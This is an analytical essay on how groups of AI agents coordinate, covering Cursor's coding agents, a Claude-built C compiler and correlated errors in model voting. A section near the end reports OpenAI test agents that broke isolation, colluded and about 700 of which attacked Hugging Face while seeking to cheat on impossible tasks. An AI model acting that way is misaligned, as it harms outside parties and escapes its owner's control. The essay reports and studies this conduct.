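In financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, 81% higher than the 0.349 scored by single agents, because members could search different sources at the same time. In a planning task set in Minecraft, groups whose members did not communicate scored 0.170, 70% lower than the 0.568 scored by single agents. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft it. A group with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another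 to check the stores and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting needed a separate agent, and the group used much of its budget on messages.

On one of the study's measures, groups without communication had 17 times as much trouble from errors as single agents, but that measure estimates extra work from the length of the transcripts. The study's other measure was the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for groups as for single agents.

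Fixing the total computing budget makes an experiment fair, but it models an army poorly because each extra vehicle would probably carry its own computer. Adding an instance would therefore not reduce the computing time available to the others.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. Newer models have replaced all of those in this study and in CooperBench, and they can do more alone, so a group may now improve results on fewer tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a newer study, measured how much text agents used instead of how often they succeeded. When agents built applications together, each agent used the least text in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups.

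### Waiting and duplicated work

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026), a report from the code editor company Cursor, describes a project in which many agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to hold a lock before changing the file, so that no two could claim the same task. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

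If the lock was the only bottleneck, this implies that each agent needed it for about 40% of its working time, which limits output to 2.5 agents' worth of work (1 ÷ 0.4), however many agents there are. Twenty agents can all stay busy only if each needs the lock for no more than 5% of the time. Any force that shares a bridge or a runway faces a similar limit. Some waiting was therefore unavoidable, but the model's errors made it much longer. Lin also reports that agents held locks for too long and sometimes forgot to release them.

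Cursor solved most of this by dividing the roles. Planners split the work into tasks, and workers each did one task without talking to other workers. Hundreds of agents then wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the company also had to remove an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. It also dropped a rule that every change must be free of errors, because a single small mistake could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way.

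The later system made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak, but that figure measures only activity, and Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use. The company also used different models for different roles, so the system was not strictly a group of copies.

Anthropic's best-known project of this kind used a single model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6, working without a leader, wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code, which went out of date as the others made changes, so it had to merge their changes into its copy before submitting its work. Each new session began with no memory of the project and relied on notes that earlier sessions had left.

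Each instance claimed a task by writing a small file, and if two claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. Then the instances tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large job. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so running sixteen instances helped no more than running one.

Duplicated work is a structural problem, but identical instances probably make it worse. Carlini writes that an instance usually picked the next most obvious problem, and the same problem is likely to look obvious to all of its copies. If sixteen agents instead each chose at random among sixteen bugs, they would cover about ten. To reduce the duplication, Carlini had an established compiler build most of Linux and left a random selection of the files to the new one, so that each instance ran into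 different bugs.

The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux, although some parts still depended on the established compiler. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review in which Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, compared the new compiler to "a competent textbook implementation". Nobody ran a single instance on the same job for comparison, so we can't tell how much the other fifteen added.

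### Misreading and drift

The best-known classification of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they examined more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems and found 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the percentage of failures in each group, apparently from an earlier edition that covered just over 200 records. About 42% came from how people had specified the task or the system, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of results.

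*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) briefly defines 13 of these kinds of failure. One of them, losing track of earlier conversation, arguably comes only partly from the model, since any working memory is finite. The other 12 seem to come from the model itself. They include ignoring instructions, repeating finished steps, stopping too early and doing something other than what the agent just reasoned it should do.

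Structural friction matters to AI groups. Cursor's twenty agents lost most of their output to waiting. Such delays are easy to overlook because records of what agents wrote show mistakes much more clearly than time lost in a queue.

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not be enough, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed." Cursor's large gains from dividing the roles support this argument. Anthropic's experience shows that the model matters too. Carlini had given earlier models the same project, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any large real program.

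Before Cursor divided the roles, its agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, as a cautious official might. The agents presumably had no careers to protect, and Lin attributes the behaviour to the lack of structure, because no agent was responsible for the hard problems. If Lin is right, some of the behaviour that armies blame on self-interest may come from unclear responsibility, and using loyal copies would not by itself prevent it.

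Vague orders also caused trouble. When Lin told the agents to implement the published standards for browsers, they spent effort on features that hardly anyone uses. He found that agents follow both good and bad instructions to the end.

### Why a vote among copies corrects so little

One way to catch a model's errors is to ask several instances and go with the majority, but this works well only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

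Kohli measured how closely the errors of each pair of models went together, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the two models always fail on the same questions. The average was 0.391. If that average is ρ, then *n* judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine models this gives 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79, so the people shared fewer errors, though they had an advantage because their own majority defined the right answer.

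*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Different AI models often make the same errors, and copies of one model probably share even more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two different models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also shared more errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that one model given the same mathematics problem several times tends to repeat its systematic mistakes. Telling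 the model to use a different strategy on each attempt did not help.

To see how this affects a vote, suppose each independent judge and each copy is wrong in 20% of cases. The copies share a blind spot that makes all of them wrong in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each copy is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others, which brings its total error rate to 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9).

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent judges | Majority wrong, copies |
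|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

The vote removes almost all the separate mistakes but none of the shared ones, so the error never falls below 10%. In this example ρ is 0.44, slightly higher than the 0.391 that Kohli measured.

Agreement can also mislead. In the example, all nine copies agree in about 41% of cases. When they do, they are wrong 24% of the time, more often than a single copy, because the blind spot always makes them agree. Real blind spots probably don't affect every copy every time, and when Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right in 91% of cases. But they would nearly always have been right if their errors had been independent.

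Discussion between agents doesn't necessarily help either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the agents dropped a correct minority view after criticising each other's answers.

Giving the copies different evidence should help more than adding votes. Nine copies that see a vehicle from nine directions are more likely to identify it than nine that study one photograph, because some of their errors depend on the angle of view. All nine will still misjudge a type of decoy that the model cannot recognise.

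Shared errors are at least easier to find. Lin noticed that major problems tended to occur repeatedly and across many agents, so a developer has a fair chance of finding one before the enemy does.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

Copies may also all take part in something that none of them should do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active among them during the attack, more than 90% joined quickly.

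The agents ran at least two models. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The 90% figure also overstates how alike the agents were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and most never joined the group. Those that did had often received impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, and they could read each other's messages.

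The agents came up with their own division of labour. One agent assigned work to many others, and some of those passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues saw duplicated effort and occasional conflicts, but concluded that the group achieved things that no agent of similar ability would have managed alone. That suggests they cooperated much better than the pairs in CooperBench, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

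Some agents accepted that they would probably fail their own task in order to get information for the rest, much like the members of Shulman's superorganisms. But the group was pursuing an aim that OpenAI, its owner, had not given it, so agency loss was large between the group and OpenAI even though it was small among the members. The thought experiment rules out this problem by assumption, but the incident shows that copies can be loyal to one another without being loyal to their commander.

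### What these cases lack

None of these groups worked under enemy fire. In CooperBench every message arrived immediately, and nobody tried to jam messages or send false ones. Agents that overwrote each other's code lost some time, but the shared project kept the earlier versions. Some military mistakes, such as sending a convoy down a mined road, can't be undone.

The work also involved no physical movement. An idle agent can take any task in a software project within seconds, wherever it was working before, whereas the rescue robot near Pokrovsk could not be used elsewhere during its 12-hour trip.

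Apart from computing power, supply was hardly an issue for these groups. The nearest thing to a supply problem was at Cursor, where hundreds of agents on one machine compiled their code at the same time and the disk could not keep up. Lin notes that giving each agent its own machine would be a trivial solution. Fuel is harder to provide because somebody has to drive it to the front, in trucks that use some of it on the way.

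The software projects also had quick and reliable feedback. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and similar aids, because instances with poor tests would have solved the wrong problem. A battle has no such tests, and a commander may not know for days whether an attack achieved its purpose. Researchers could come closer to battle conditions by letting copies of one model command the vehicles on one side of a mock battle like those in the Mojave Desert. The copies would have to find a moving opponent, keep their vehicles fuelled and make decisions based on late reports, and researchers could compare their results with the human resident force's record.
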